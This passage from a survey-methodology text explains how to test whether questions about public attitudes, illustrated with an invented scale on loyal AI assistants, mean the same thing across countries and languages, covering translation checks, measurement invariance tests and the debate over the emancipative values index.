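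The reverse comparison uses several languages within one country. French-speaking and German-speaking Swiss live under the same federal government, so that government can't explain a difference between their answers. Questions about political trust and satisfaction were at least partly comparable across language groups in Belgium, Estonia, Switzerland and Ukraine, once analysts allowed for differences in how the groups responded. This is encouraging for multilingual countries, but those questions concern national institutions that all the groups know, and questions that use a value word such as "loyal" could be less comparable.

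If Country A has a minority who grew up speaking Country B's language, the team could survey them without any second-language effect. An average near 3.8 would suggest that living in Country A matters more than the language. An average near 3.2 would be harder to interpret, because the minority may share a religion or television channels with Country B as well as a language. The team should also record who could have answered in either language. If bilinguals choose which language to answer in, those who prefer the majority language may differ in schooling or in how closely they follow politics, and those differences would affect the comparison between languages.

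### Two translations given to random halves

None of these comparisons shows how much the answers depend on the translators' choice of wording. To measure that, the team can commission two independent translations, review each one, and give each to a random half of the sample in Country B. The respondents are members of the public answering in their own language, so the result doesn't depend on bilinguals. The test is also cheap, since the survey has to reach these people anyway.

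Suppose 500 people in Country B read that an assistant should "stand faithfully by" its user and average 3.2, while another 500 read a second translation and average 3.45. The translators' choice of words then changes the average by 0.25 points, nearly half the gap between the countries. With groups of this size and a standard deviation of 1.1, the margin of error for the difference between the two versions is about 0.14 points, and the team would have an 80% chance of detecting a difference of 0.2 points. Little published evidence shows how much results usually differ between two competent translations of a value question, so a team can't rely on a typical figure.

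The test does not show which version is closer to the source question. The team has to judge that from interviews or probes, preferably before it sees the averages. A higher average in Country B does not mean the translation is better, even if it brings the two countries closer together. Two versions can also give similar results because they share a fault, for instance if both translators choose words that suggest a servant. The team could guard against this by describing the intended behaviour in the second version instead of using another word for "loyal".

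### A changed outlook or an artefact

Suppose the team has ruled out poor translation and the effect of answering in a second language, and bilinguals still give lower answers in B's language. The remaining explanation is that the language brings to mind the outlook of the people who speak it, which psychologists call cultural frame switching. Researchers disagree about what this means for comparing values.

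One view is that the shift is a measurement artefact, because a person who answers 4 in one language and 3 in the other has not changed values between the two questionnaires. Białek and colleagues take this view, warning that the language of a test can distort findings about cultures. The Kenyan results on voting support them, since if language can change how people report their past behaviour, it could just as easily change how they report their values.

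On the other view, people who live in two cultures have two genuine sets of associations. In a study in *methods, data, analyses*, Diana Zavala-Rojas suggests that bilinguals may hold two opinions on some topics, and that each comes to mind in its own language. She asked 255 bilinguals in the Netherlands about politics twice in the same session, first in Dutch and then in Arabic, English, German, Papiamento or Turkish, with unrelated questions in between. The averages hardly differed. Average satisfaction with politics, for example, was 3.61 in Dutch and 3.87 in the other language, on a scale from 0 to 10. But the correlations between the same attitude in the two languages ranged from 0.64 to 0.79, after correction for random error in the items. If the two versions had measured exactly the same thing, the correlations should have been close to 1.

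Her interpretation is plausible, but the design doesn't rule out others. Everyone answered in Dutch first, and no group answered in Dutch twice, so some of the shortfall could come from being asked the same questions again. She also had to combine the five languages because some groups had only about 30 people. If Turkish had raised satisfaction and German had lowered it, the combined averages would have hidden both effects.

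If the second view is right, people in Country B always have the outlook that goes with their language. Subtracting 0.3 points from the gap would remove part of what makes the country different, and the remaining 0.3 would be the gap for an imaginary population that lives in Country B but thinks in A's language. The two views also suit different purposes. A team that wants to know how people in Country B see loyal assistants in daily life should leave the effect of language in the gap. If the team claims that each person's value stays the same whatever language they speak, an answer that changes with the language of the questionnaire is evidence against the claim.

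The team can gather some evidence about which explanation fits. Zavala-Rojas cites research in which only bilinguals who had absorbed both cultures switched between outlooks. If the 0.3-point shift appears among people in Country A who grew up with B's culture, but not among those who learned the language at school, a change of outlook is a reasonable explanation. However, the first group may also notice connotations that the others miss, so the team could give the bilinguals both translations. If the shift disappears with the second translation, the first one probably caused it, and both views would count that part of the gap as an artefact. If the shift persists, the team should publish the original gap of 0.6 points alongside the bilinguals' result and its margin of error, rather than a corrected gap of 0.3.

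## Testing measurement invariance

If a questionnaire has several items on the same construct, the polling team can also check the answers for signs that an item works differently in one country. This is a test of measurement invariance, which means that people with the same level of a construct give the same answers on average, wherever they live. Leitgöb, Seddig and colleagues (2023), in *Measurement invariance in the social sciences*, cite a 2014 review which found that very few comparative studies ran such a test before comparing countries, though such tests have since become much more common.

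### The factor model

The test relies on a model of how a construct produces an answer:

x = τ + λη + ε

Here x is a person's answer to an item, and η (eta) is the person's level of the construct, such as how loyal they think an AI assistant should be. The intercept τ (tau) is the answer expected from someone at η = 0. The loading λ (lambda) is how many points the answer rises when η rises by one unit. The error ε (epsilon) is everything else that affects the answer, such as a misread word or a passing mood, and it averages zero. If an item has an intercept of 3 and a loading of 0.8, a person at η = 1 should answer 3.8 on average.

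Nobody can observe η, so it has no natural unit or zero point. Analysts usually fix the unit by setting the loading of one item to 1 in every country, and fix the zero point by setting the average of η to 0 in one country. Cieciuch, Davidov and colleagues (2019), in *How to Obtain Comparable Measures for Cross-National Comparisons*, warn that fixing the unit this way assumes the chosen item has the same loading everywhere. They advise first checking which item comes closest to this.

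The loadings come from the way answers vary together. If people who want a loyal assistant also tend to want one that keeps secrets, both items will have substantial loadings. The intercepts come from the averages. Averaging the equation over everybody in a country removes the error and leaves

average answer = τ + λα

where α (alpha) is the country's average level of the construct. Two countries can therefore have different average answers because α differs, which is a real difference in attitudes, or because the item has a different intercept or loading in each country, which is not.

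### Configural, metric and scalar invariance

Analysts fit this model to all the countries at once, then make it stricter step by step, checking each time how much worse it reproduces the data. This is usually called multiple-group confirmatory factor analysis.

| Level | What must be the same in every country | What researchers may then compare |
|---|---|---|
| Configural | Which items measure which construct | Nothing yet |
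| Metric | The loadings as well | How the construct relates to other things, such as age |
| Scalar | The loadings and the intercepts | Averages |

(There is also a strict level, with equal error variances, but Leitgöb and colleagues note that most studies leave it out because comparing averages does not require it.)

Suppose people in Country B understand "take the user's side" as a question about fairness in quarrels, and their answers have nothing to do with loyalty or secrets. The invented loyalty scale would then fail the configural test, because one of its items would not measure loyalty there. If the item did measure loyalty in Country B, but with a loading of 0.3 instead of 0.8, the scale would fail the metric test. A one-unit difference in loyalty between two people would show up as 0.3 points in Country B and 0.8 in the other country.

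With equal loadings, a unit of η is the same size in both countries, so the team can ask whether age makes more difference to views on loyalty in one country than in the other. It still can't compare averages, because the scales may have different zero points, as Celsius and Kelvin do. Comparing averages also requires equal intercepts, which Cieciuch and colleagues report are harder to find than equal loadings.

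The loyalty scale has too few items for a configural test. Its three items provide three variances and three covariances, and the model estimates six quantities from them (two loadings, the variance of η and three error variances), so it will fit perfectly whatever the data. The team can check that all the loadings are positive and reasonably large, but it would need a fourth item to test whether the model is wrong.

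### How much worse is too much

Researchers traditionally compare two steps with a chi-square test, but with thousands of respondents the test rejects models over trivial differences. Most researchers now use fit indices instead. The comparative fit index (CFI) compares the model with one in which the items are unrelated, and 1 is a perfect score. The RMSEA measures misfit relative to the model's simplicity, and the SRMR measures how far the model's correlations are from the observed ones. Lower RMSEA and SRMR values indicate better fit.

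The most popular rule comes from simulations that Chen published in 2007. Under this rule, a step fails if CFI falls by more than 0.01, especially if RMSEA also rises by more than 0.015 or SRMR by more than 0.03 (0.01 at the scalar step). But Chen simulated only two groups. *Measurement Invariance of Liberal and Authoritarian Notions of Democracy* (Sokolov, 2021) mentions later work suggesting that a fall in CFI of 0.02 is acceptable at the metric step when there are more than about ten groups.

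A fixed cut-off can make similar results look very different. In *Beyond Killer Robots*, the scale of support for military AI failed the scalar test because CFI fell by 0.015. When the analysis treated lethal and non-lethal uses as separate attitudes, CFI fell by 0.009, just inside the limit. *Beyond Killer Robots* sensibly calls this approximate invariance.

A more serious limitation is that CFI measures the fit of the whole model, not how many points a country's average is off. CFI can fall only slightly even when one item in a long scale is badly biased, and it can fall a lot when many small biases cancel out in the average. A team should therefore also publish the estimated differences in intercepts, in points on the answer scale.

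### Answers on a five-point scale

The factor model assumes answers can take any value, but respondents to the loyalty scale can only choose a whole number from 1 to 5. An ordinal model instead places thresholds between the options, as King and colleagues' vignette model does. Scalar invariance then means equal loadings and equal thresholds, as in *Racial Comparability in Authoritarianism Scales* (2026), which compares racial groups.

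Researchers disagree about how much ignoring the steps matters. Davidov, Schmidt and Schwartz (2008), in *Bringing Values Back In*, cite an argument that it can distort results differently in different groups, but also simulations in which it hardly raised the risk of a wrong conclusion. They used the ordinary model for a scale with six options. Rudnev and colleagues, in *methods, data, analyses*, ran an ordinal test of a scale of alienation in several European countries. CFI still fell by 0.016 when they first required scalar invariance, so the scale failed that test even though the model allowed for the steps. The choice of model is likely to matter more when there are only three or four options, or when most answers are at one end, as they would be for a statement that an assistant should not betray its user. Running both models takes little extra work.

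### The loyalty scale, item by item

Suppose the polling team uses all three items in a new survey, with invented numbers that are separate from the earlier ones. The loadings are the same in both countries, and we set the average of η in Country A to 0.

| Item | Loading | Average in Country A | Average in Country B | Gap | Gap divided by loading |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Be loyal to the user | 1 | 3.00 | 3.30 | 0.30 | 0.30 |
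| Keep the user's secrets | 0.8 | 3.00 | 3.24 | 0.24 | 0.30 |
| Take the user's side | 0.8 | 3.00 | 3.84 | 0.84 | 1.05 |

If the intercepts are equal, the gap on each item is λα, so dividing the gap by the loading λ should give the same α for every item. The items on loyalty and secrets both give 0.3. If the true difference is 0.3, the average for taking sides in Country B should be 3.24 (3 + 0.8 × 0.3), but it is 3.84, which is 0.6 points too high. Perhaps the translators chose a phrase that means giving someone general support, which is easier to agree with than siding with them in a dispute.

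A team that skipped the test would average the three items and report a gap of 0.46 points. The real difference would account for 0.26 points (0.3 multiplied by the average loading of 0.87). The inflated item would account for the other 0.20 (0.6 divided by three), so more than two-fifths of the reported gap would be an artefact.

The scalar test would show that something is wrong but not where. To find out, analysts test single items for differential item functioning, in which people with the same level of the construct answer an item differently depending on their group. One method adds the country to the equation:

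x = τ + λη + βg + ε

Here g is 0 for people in Country A and 1 for people in Country B, and β (beta) is the difference that remains between people with the same η. In the example, β is 0.6 for taking sides and 0 for the other two items. The basic version assumes that β is the same for people who want a lot of loyalty and people who want little, so according to Leitgöb and colleagues, it misses differences in loadings unless the analyst adds a term that lets β change with η. But it works with smaller samples than the step-by-step procedure.

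One biased item can make the others look biased too. If the analyst estimated the difference in η from the simple average of all three items, the result would be 0.53 (0.46 divided by 0.87) instead of 0.3. The loyalty item would then seem 0.23 points too low in Country B, the secrets item 0.18 too low and the item on taking sides 0.42 too high. Analysts therefore need some anchor items, which they have reasons beyond the statistics to trust. Cognitive interviews and web probing can provide those reasons.

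### A bias that looks like a real difference

The estimate of 0.3 depends on trusting the two items that agree. The averages would fit equally well if the item on taking sides were sound and the other two were faulty. The true difference would then be 1.05, and Country B's answers would be 0.75 points too low on loyalty and 0.60 too low on secrets.

Those two errors are in the same proportion as the loadings, 1 to 0.8, which is why the two items seem to confirm each other. The problem is a general one. Suppose that in Country B the intercept of every item is higher by some number c multiplied by the item's loading. The average answer is then

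τ + cλ + λα = τ + λ(α + c)

which is exactly what an unbiased scale would produce in a country where the true average was higher by c. If c is 0.5 and the two publics have identical attitudes, Country B averages 3.5, 3.4 and 3.4. The scale passes the scalar test perfectly, and the team reports a difference of 0.5 that doesn't exist. A larger sample would only make the false result more precise.

This could easily happen because all three items contain the words "AI assistant". If the translation of "assistant" suggests a trusted friend, people in Country B may agree more with every item, especially the one that depends most on loyalty.

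A habit of agreeing has nearly the same effect. If it adds 0.3 points to each item in Country B, all three averages are 3.3. A false difference of 0.34 in the construct would reproduce each average to within 0.05 points, so only a very large survey could detect the problem. The reversed item about staying neutral has a negative loading, so adding it would help distinguish the habit from a real preference for loyalty, which would lower that item's average instead of raising it.

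If a scale passes the scalar test, its items are either unbiased or biased in much the same way. Comparison with outside data can sometimes show which. *Multidimensional Political Attitudes and Polarization Across 141 Countries* (2026) combines several survey programmes that cover many of the same countries. Estimates of where a country's population stands can differ by up to 0.7 standard deviations between programmes, but differ by only 0.05 to 0.11 between successive waves of the same programme. The choice of questionnaire therefore mattered far more than the passing of a few years. The comparison cannot detect a bias that all the programmes share in one country, and the paper acknowledges that its most consequential assumption, invariance across countries, is not exactly true.

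### When the scalar test fails

Analysts have three common ways to estimate differences between countries when some intercepts or loadings are unequal. Each replaces the assumption of full equality with a weaker one.

Partial invariance means the analyst lets the faulty items differ between countries and keeps the rest equal. In the loyalty example, the team would give the item on taking sides its own intercept in Country B and use the other two items to estimate a difference of 0.3. The usual minimum is two items with equal loadings and intercepts. Leitgöb and colleagues report that a few studies found this insufficient, while a detailed simulation in 2019 found that it works well under various conditions.

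Partial invariance assumes that the items kept equal across groups really are equal. Analysts often choose these items by using software output to decide which constraint to relax next, until the model fits. In *methods, data, analyses*, Vera Lomazzi reports the criticism that this can be arbitrary, since other choices might fit equally well, and that a good fit does not guarantee unbiased averages. *Racial Comparability in Authoritarianism Scales* also estimates a model with full invariance, which shows how much the result depends on freeing the suspect items.

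With alignment, the analyst doesn't have to choose items by hand. The analyst fits the configural model, in which every loading and intercept is free to differ between countries, and the software looks for the country averages and variances that minimize those differences. The method is designed to leave a few large discrepancies rather than many small ones. For the loyalty scale, a difference of 0.3 between the country averages leaves discrepancies of 0, 0 and 0.6, while a difference of 0.53 leaves 0.23, 0.18 and 0.42, so alignment would choose 0.3. It assumes that most loadings and intercepts are equal across countries. If most were faulty in the same way, alignment would treat the faulty ones as correct.

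The developers of alignment first suggested trusting the averages if no more than 20% of the loadings and intercepts differ, and later raised the limit to 25%. Above that, they recommend a simulation. *Reconsidering Global Comparisons of Scientist Trustworthiness* (2026), whose 12-item scale failed the scalar test, also requires an R² above 0.90. At that level, differences in the construct account for nearly all the variation between countries in an item's loadings or intercepts.

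Approximate Bayesian invariance lets every loading and intercept vary slightly between countries. The analyst sets the amount in advance, for instance by assuming that the differences have a mean of zero and a variance of 0.01, so that 95% of them fall within 0.2 of zero. This suits a survey of many countries with lots of small differences that cancel out, but not the loyalty scale, whose one large bias of 0.6 lies far outside that range. Leitgöb and colleagues explain that the method would pull such a value towards the average and distort the unbiased items to compensate. The choice of variance also matters. Early work accepted 0.05, but Sokolov cites more recent simulations in which ranking countries accurately could require 0.005 to 0.01.

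### Schwartz's values in the European Social Survey

Davidov and colleagues tested the old 21-item Human Values Scale on 20 countries in the survey's first round. The model could not separate all ten of Schwartz's values because some pairs, such as power and achievement, were too highly correlated. The researchers merged three such pairs, leaving seven values, and let four items count towards an additional value. CFI was 0.91 for both the configural and metric models, which is near the bottom of what researchers usually accept, and fell to 0.82 for the scalar model.

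Researchers could therefore use the scale to study how values relate to age or voting in different countries, but not to rank all 20 countries by their averages. RMSEA was 0.02 even for the scalar model, which indicates very good fit, so a team that looked only at that index would have concluded that the scale could be used to rank them.

Smaller comparisons were more successful. For Denmark and Spain, the researchers freed five of the 21 intercepts and reached partial scalar invariance. Spaniards then rated security 0.91 points higher than Danes on the six-point scale, while Danes rated hedonism 0.40 points higher. More items also seem to help. *A comparison of the invariance properties of the PVQ-40 and the PVQ-21* (Cieciuch and Davidov, 2012) reports partial scalar invariance between Germany and Poland for nine of the ten values with a 40-item version. Schwartz and Cieciuch (2022) tested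 a newer questionnaire on 53,472 people in 49 cultural groups and 32 language versions. Almost all its values reached metric invariance, which supports comparing relationships but not averages.

Invariance at one time does not guarantee it at another. *Measurement invariance of human values across time and countries* covers 374,565 respondents from all 11 rounds that used the old scale, from 2002 to 2024. When the analysis ignored the year, patterns of average values were comparable across countries, but results from particular countries in particular rounds were not always comparable. Of the 35 countries that took part more than once, only 17 had equal loadings over time. In the others, an apparent change in values could partly be a change in how the items work.

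No invariance results for the new 20-item scale had appeared by early December 2026. Sommer and colleagues left these tests until the Round 12 data were available, and *Delivering the European Social Survey's mixed-mode round* (Hanson, Fitzgerald and Reece, 2026) gave November 2026 and April 2027 as the planned release dates. Analysts will have to test invariance between interviews and self-completed questionnaires as well as between countries, since 28 of the 31 expected countries were to use both methods. Stimulation and hedonism each have only one item in the new scale, down from two in the old one, so analysts can test them only as parts of broader groups of values.

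### Gender roles and democracy in the World Values Survey

Lomazzi tested a five-item scale of gender-role attitudes with 89,320 people in 59 countries. One item was "On the whole, men make better political leaders than women". Under the step-by-step procedure, the scale did not reach even partial scalar invariance. Lomazzi dropped the most problematic item, which states that being a housewife is as fulfilling as working for pay, and then removed countries until 27 were left. She accepted partial scalar invariance for these, although CFI fell by 0.016 at the last step, more than her limit of 0.01.

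In the first alignment analysis, 50.8% of the loadings and intercepts differed. After Lomazzi removed the housewife item and 25 countries, the figure fell to 21.0%, which she considered acceptable for the remaining 34 countries (35 in the abstract). But only 18 countries are on both of her final lists. Australia and the United States are comparable with the others only under one method, and Nigeria and Pakistan only under the other. Whether a country counts as comparable evidently depends on the method and on which countries the analyst removes first.

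Sokolov examined three items that measure a liberal understanding of democracy in 60 countries. Respondents rated how essential free elections, civil rights and equal rights for women are to democracy, on a scale from 1 to 10. Neither full nor partial scalar invariance held. The Bayesian model fitted best with the loosest setting tested, a variance of 0.1. That setting lets intercepts and loadings vary by about 0.6, which is hard to call approximate equality. In the alignment analysis, between 37% and 55% of countries had a deviating intercept, depending on the item.

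Sokolov nevertheless concludes that the aligned averages are comparable, because a simulation recovered them almost perfectly, with correlations above 0.98. The simulation generated new data on the assumption that the aligned results were correct, so it shows only that the method can find the right averages if its own solution is correct. Some countries also ranked noticeably differently on the aligned averages than on the simple ones.

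Three other items failed even the configural test. They cover whether rule by religious authorities, army takeovers and obedience to rulers are essential to democracy. Sokolov argues that the test does not suit these items, since a person who favours religious rule need not favour military rule. The same argument appears in the dispute over the World Values Survey's measure of emancipative values.

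### Why one question is not enough

Public consultations on AI often ask only one question about each topic, and none of these methods can test a question on its own. Suppose the team had asked only the loyalty item and found averages of 3.0 in Country A and 3.3 in Country B. Country B's average is τ + λα, and the data can't separate the two parts. The intercept could be 3.0 with a true difference of 0.3, or 3.3 with no true difference. The loading is unknown too, because there are no other items to correlate with this one.

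Testing measurement invariance requires multiple items that measure the same construct, so combining unrelated questions does not work. An analyst also cannot add missing items after the data are collected. For a single question, evidence that it means the same thing across languages has to come from interviews and probes, from bilinguals, or from giving two translations to random halves of a sample.

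A team that is still planning its consultation can cover fewer topics. With room for 30 questions, it could ask about 24 topics instead of 30, using four questions for each of the two topics it most wants to compare across countries and one for each of the others.

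## Whether a failed invariance test rules out comparing countries

Large surveys often fail the scalar invariance test, as the Human Values Scale did in 20 European countries and the gender-role scale did in 59. Many methodologists conclude that researchers must not compare country averages when this happens. Others reply that a failure is weak evidence against a comparison, and that researchers learn more by checking the averages against other facts about each country. The main dispute is over the emancipative values index, which the political scientist Christian Welzel built from World Values Survey questions.

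### The emancipative values index

The index is meant to measure how strongly people want to live free from domination. It combines 12 items in four groups. The autonomy items cover whether children should learn independence, imagination and obedience, and favoring obedience lowers the score. The choice items cover how acceptable people find divorce, abortion and homosexuality. The equality items cover women's access to education, jobs and political leadership. The voice items cover free speech and having more say in government, at work and in the community.

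Sokolov (2018), in *The Index of Emancipative Values*, summarises an earlier test by Alemán and Woods, who used data from 1981 to 2014 and found that the survey's value measures were mostly not comparable, except among a small number of Western post-industrial countries. But their test of emancipative values covered only four of Welzel's ten cultural zones. Sokolov extended it to all ten, and the index failed even the configural test. In every zone, at least one item had a loading that was negative, below 0.3 or indistinguishable from zero. Only the three choice items were comparable across countries, and only under approximate Bayesian invariance.

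Rudnev (2016), in *Is measurement invariance just a nonsense?*, describes a similar experience with an older index from the same research programme. Its items differed so much between countries that his models never produced a solution. In a response in Rudnev (2016), *Christian Welzel addresses my criticism*, Welzel complained that scholars who insist on internal coherence reject measures that have strong and important links with other variables.

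### Reflective and formative measures

Whether the test applies at all depends on how the items relate to the construct. In a reflective scale, the construct causes the answers. The factor model assumes this: a person who wants a loyal AI assistant will for that reason tend to agree with all three invented loyalty items. In a formative index, the answers make up the construct, which is simply their weighted sum:

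η = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + w₃x₃

Bratt (2025), in *Benefits of a Pragmatic Approach*, gives the example of adding up the units of alcohol a person drinks. Someone who drinks a lot of beer may drink no wine, so the items need not be correlated for the total to be right. A factor model could fit such answers badly in every country, but that would not be a reason to distrust the total.

Welzel and Ronald Inglehart argued in 2016 that the emancipative values index is formative. It adds up a society's progress in several areas, so they see no fault in weak or uneven correlations between the items. Sokolov replies that if the next survey left out one of the four groups of items, researchers would probably carry on with the other three and expect similar results. They would then be treating the items as interchangeable signs of one underlying value, which is how a reflective scale works. Welzel had also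 used factor analysis to support the index in 2013. Meuleman, Żółtak and colleagues (2022), in *Why Measurement Invariance is Important in Comparative Research*, likewise find too little theoretical argument for the formative view.

Sokolov also points out that the items correlate strongly when he pools all countries, as they should in a reflective scale. This is less convincing, because pooled correlations come partly from differences between countries, which could also make the items of a formative index correlate. He later accepted the formative view for another measure, the World Values Survey items on religious rule and army takeovers. In *Comparability of Formative Measures in Cross-National Surveys* (2021), he reasons that someone who thinks both are essential to democracy probably misunderstands democracy more than someone who thinks only one is.

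Calling an index formative doesn't make it comparable. If a "glass" of wine is twice as large in one country as in another, the totals will be wrong, and a factor model may not reveal it. Researchers who simply add up the items also assume, as Sokolov notes, that every item counts equally and contains no error. A formative index therefore needs evidence for each item, from probes, bilinguals or alternative translations. The team should decide whether its measure is formative or reflective before it sees the data. The loyalty scale is reflective because its designers meant the three items as signs of one attitude, and they can't reasonably call it formative after it fails the invariance test.

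### Checking the averages against outside facts

Welzel, Brunkert and colleagues (2021), in *Non-Invariance?*, argue that a measure should be judged by whether it is linked to the things theory predicts. The index does very well on this criterion. Across about 60 countries, its national averages correlate at 0.83 with an index of effective democracy.

Part of their case is that individual errors cancel out in national averages. Sokolov replies that some errors are shared. He writes a person's answer as

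y = η + u + ε

where ε is the person's own error and u is an error common to everyone in the country, such as a translation that sounds unusually appealing. Averaging over thousands of people removes ε but leaves u.

How much harm this does depends on where the other measure comes from. Suppose two measures come from the same survey, and in each of them a share b of the variation between national averages is bias that has nothing to do with the true values. If the true averages correlate at ρ and the biases correlate at κ, the observed correlation is

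r = (1 − b)ρ + bκ

With b = 0.5, ρ = 0.3 and κ = 0.9, the observed correlation is 0.6, twice the true correlation. Translation errors and answering habits often affect many items in a questionnaire, so a high κ is realistic. Strong correlations between two sets of survey answers are therefore poor evidence that either set is comparable across countries.

The democracy index does not come from the World Values Survey. If the survey's bias is unrelated to democracy, it can only weaken the survey measure's correlation with the index, to r = ρ√(1 − b), where ρ is the correlation without bias and b is the share of the variation between countries that comes from bias. Since ρ cannot exceed 1, an observed correlation of 0.83 means that b is at most 1 − 0.83², or 0.31. At least two-thirds of the variation between countries would then be real. This is a serious point in Welzel's favour, and Sokolov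 conceded in 2021 slides that random country-level error is more likely to hide a relationship than to create one.

But the bias may well be related to democracy. People in less democratic countries may be more afraid to state unpopular opinions, or may agree more readily with a pollster. In *Evidence of Validity Does not Rule out Systematic Bias*, Fischer, Karl and colleagues (2023) used two simulations and World Values Survey data on choice to show that biased data can still produce the correlations that theory predicts. Suppose, for example, that people everywhere want equally loyal AI assistants, but agree more readily with any statement in countries with less schooling. Average support for loyalty would then fall as schooling rises, as it would if education made people wary of loyal assistants.

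Meuleman and colleagues add that a correlation across countries can't establish that the averages are comparable, because it already assumes they are. That goes a little too far, since a correlation of 0.83 with an independent measure would be very surprising if the averages were mostly random noise. The correlation makes random bias an unlikely explanation, but it can't rule out bias that varies with economic or political development.

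Even if all the bias is random, the correlation supports a broad pattern across countries but not a comparison of any two. If bias made up 31% of the variance in national averages, which is the limit, its standard deviation would be 0.56 times that of the averages. The error in the difference between two countries would have a standard deviation of 0.79 (0.56 × √2) on the same scale, so two countries whose averages differ by that much could easily have the same values.

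A strong correlation for a whole index may also not show which items produce it. When Sokolov separated the four groups of items, choice correlated with effective democracy at 0.81 and equality at 0.73, but voice and autonomy at only 0.58 and 0.57. Choice and equality together explained 66% of the variation in democracy, compared with 69% for the full index. A reader who saw only the overall result would wrongly conclude that all four kinds of value matter about equally.

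### Answers that pile up at one end

Welzel and colleagues' second argument is that correlations between items can differ across countries for purely arithmetic reasons. Suppose 50% of people in one country accept divorce and 2% accept homosexuality. Even if everyone in that 2% also accepts divorce, the correlation between the two yes/no answers is only 0.14, because answers to the second question hardly vary. In a country where half the people accept each, the correlation could be as high as 1. The items would appear to work differently in the two countries even if everyone understood them in the same way.

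Welzel, Kruse and Brunkert (2023), in *Against the Mainstream*, offer a mathematical proof that differences between averages on a closed scale produce non-invariance. They conclude that a failed test doesn't establish whether people understood the questions differently. They are right, so a failed test doesn't prove that a translation is bad. But it also isn't evidence that people understood the questions the same way.

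Meuleman and colleagues reply that models for ordered answers can recover strong correlations even when the averages lie near the end of the scale. Sokolov had used such a model, and the emancipative values index still failed. He also found differences among the three Western zones, where support for these values is highest. Averages near the end of the scale are therefore unlikely to fully explain this index's failure, though they could fully explain the failure of others.

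In the case of Libya, the two sides accept the same facts but disagree about whether the survey item is biased. An overwhelming majority of Libyans reject homosexuality in the survey, and same-sex relations are illegal there. Kusano, Napier and Jost (2025) recount the dispute in *The Mismeasure of Culture*. Fischer and colleagues think the item is biased because the law makes people hide more tolerant views. Welzel and colleagues think the law is part of the culture that the item should capture. The item may well be a sound measure of what people in Libya are willing to say, but it is a much less safe measure of what they privately believe, and researchers should say which they mean.

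### Later doubts about routine testing

Kusano, Napier and Jost object to invariance tests more generally. Psychologists developed the tests to make selection fair, for example when employers or universities choose between individuals from different groups. Cultural influence on the answers is a nuisance there, but it may be what researchers want to study when they compare cultures. That doesn't mean the test removes cultural differences. Scalar invariance allows the averages of two countries to differ by any amount, as long as the difference is consistent across the items.

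Kusano, Napier and Jost's main evidence is an eight-item scale on whether people see their society as fair, which students and others answered in 30 countries. The scale failed the usual tests, and alignment flagged 52% of the loadings and intercepts. Yet the simple national averages correlated at 0.60 with the quality of government, more strongly than the aligned averages did. Kusano, Napier and Jost conclude that alignment had removed real differences. Sokolov saw a similar drop in his own data, from 0.81 to 0.70, when he adjusted the averages for choice, but he interpreted it as the removal of bias. The correlation would fall under either explanation, so either could be right. The 52% is also more than double the 25% that alignment's developers accept, so by their rule the aligned averages were already suspect.

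An analyst who looks only at outside correlates can miss a habit of agreeing with survey items, which may explain India's results in this study. India scored high on the fairness scale despite its low ratings for government, and the paper leaves this for later research to explain. Excluding India strengthened most of the correlations but hardly changed those for the two reversed items, which say that society is getting worse or needs radical change. A habit of agreeing would produce this pattern because it raises the score on ordinary items and lowers it on reversed ones.

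Bratt found that in some surveys, simple averages and aligned scores give similar results. He compared the two for trust in other people and in political institutions, using answers from 546,954 people in 39 European countries. Full scalar invariance failed, but within each survey round the two sets of country scores correlated at 0.98 or higher. Changes over time were less reliable. For political trust in Belgium, the two methods correlated at only 0.79.

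He also found that the test missed a known bias. During the pandemic, nine of the 31 countries in Round 10 of the European Social Survey replaced interviewers with questionnaires that people filled in themselves. Reported trust fell sharply in those countries and recovered in the next round, when interviewers returned. Yet alignment flagged fewer faults in Round 10 (18% of the loadings and intercepts for political trust) than in the rounds before and after it (27% and 23%). The change presumably lowered the answers to all the trust items together, and such a bias looks like a real difference in trust.

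Bratt quotes two other critical papers. Robitzsch and Lüdtke warn that the test should not replace the non-statistical work of showing that questions are equivalent, though they consider it useful for understanding data quality. Funder and Gardiner call the tone of the debate "prohibitionist" and worry that it penalises researchers who collect data abroad instead of on their own campus. On the other side, *Measurement Invariance Testing Works* defends the test with five experiments. In one, some participants answered questions about the meaning of life and others about the meaning of "gavagai", a nonsense word. A test that can distinguish these two cases is worth running, but experiments with such obvious differences do not show how well it detects subtle ones, such as a translation of "loyal" that sounds slightly servile.

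### Deciding what to report

After a failed test, the team should therefore do more analysis before it publishes or abandons the comparison. In the invented survey where the loyalty scale failed the scalar test, Country B was ahead by 0.30 points on loyalty, 0.24 on secrets and 0.84 on taking sides. The team wants to report that people in Country B want a more loyal assistant. It can repeat the estimate under different assumptions to find out how much bias would reverse that conclusion.

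| Assumption | Estimated difference in the construct (B minus A) |
|---|---|
| Ignore the disagreement between the items | 0.53 |
| The loyalty and secrets items are sound | 0.30 |
| Only the item on taking sides is sound | 1.05 |
| The loyalty and secrets items are sound, but a habit of agreeing adds 0.2 points in Country B | About 0.1 |
| The same, but the habit adds 0.3 points | About 0 |

Country B scores higher whichever items the team trusts, so the failed test is not the main threat to the conclusion. A habit of agreeing with statements is a greater threat, because an effect of just under 0.3 points would remove the difference. The team should check for this habit using the reversed item about neutrality or unrelated questions from the same survey.

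Leaving out one item at a time shows how much each affects the result. The gap between the simple averages is 0.46 points with all three items. It falls to 0.27 without "take the user's side" and rises to 0.54 or 0.57 without one of the others. If interviews show that the translators changed the meaning of "take the user's side", the team should leave it out of the comparison and publish the result both with and without it. Dropping the item without such evidence would be arbitrary.

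A study of many countries should also check its ranking. Bratt warns that scores from two methods can correlate at 0.98 and still differ greatly for one or two countries, so it is better to plot the scores than to rely on the correlation. If the order changes with the method, researchers can report broad groups instead of ranks, and put a country in the top group only if it belongs there under every reasonable method. With many countries, they can also compare the averages with outside measures, preferably ones that do not come from surveys. Sokolov's slides recommend checking that the averages are more closely related to these measures than to signs of poor data. For example, political repression explained 64% of the variation between countries in the belief that army rule is part of democracy, while a measure of the habit of agreeing explained 20%. Kusano, Napier and Jost admit that such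 checks are of little use for comparing only two countries, because they differ in too many ways.

Researchers can often still compare patterns within countries when they can't compare the countries' averages. If the loadings are equal, the team can compare the size of the gap between young and old people in the two countries. Even if the loadings differ, it can report whether young people want more loyalty than old people in each country, provided that the items measure the same construct in both. Bratt recommends using non-invariant data this way to see whether a relationship recurs in different places.

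The team should report a range if every plausible assumption gives a difference in the same direction but of a different size. If probes support the loyalty and secrets items, and other evidence limits the habit of agreeing to 0.2 points, the range is roughly 0.1 to 0.3. Without the probes, the upper end would be 1.05. The team also has to extend both ends to allow for sampling error, which simple averages made look smaller than aligned scores did in Bratt's data.

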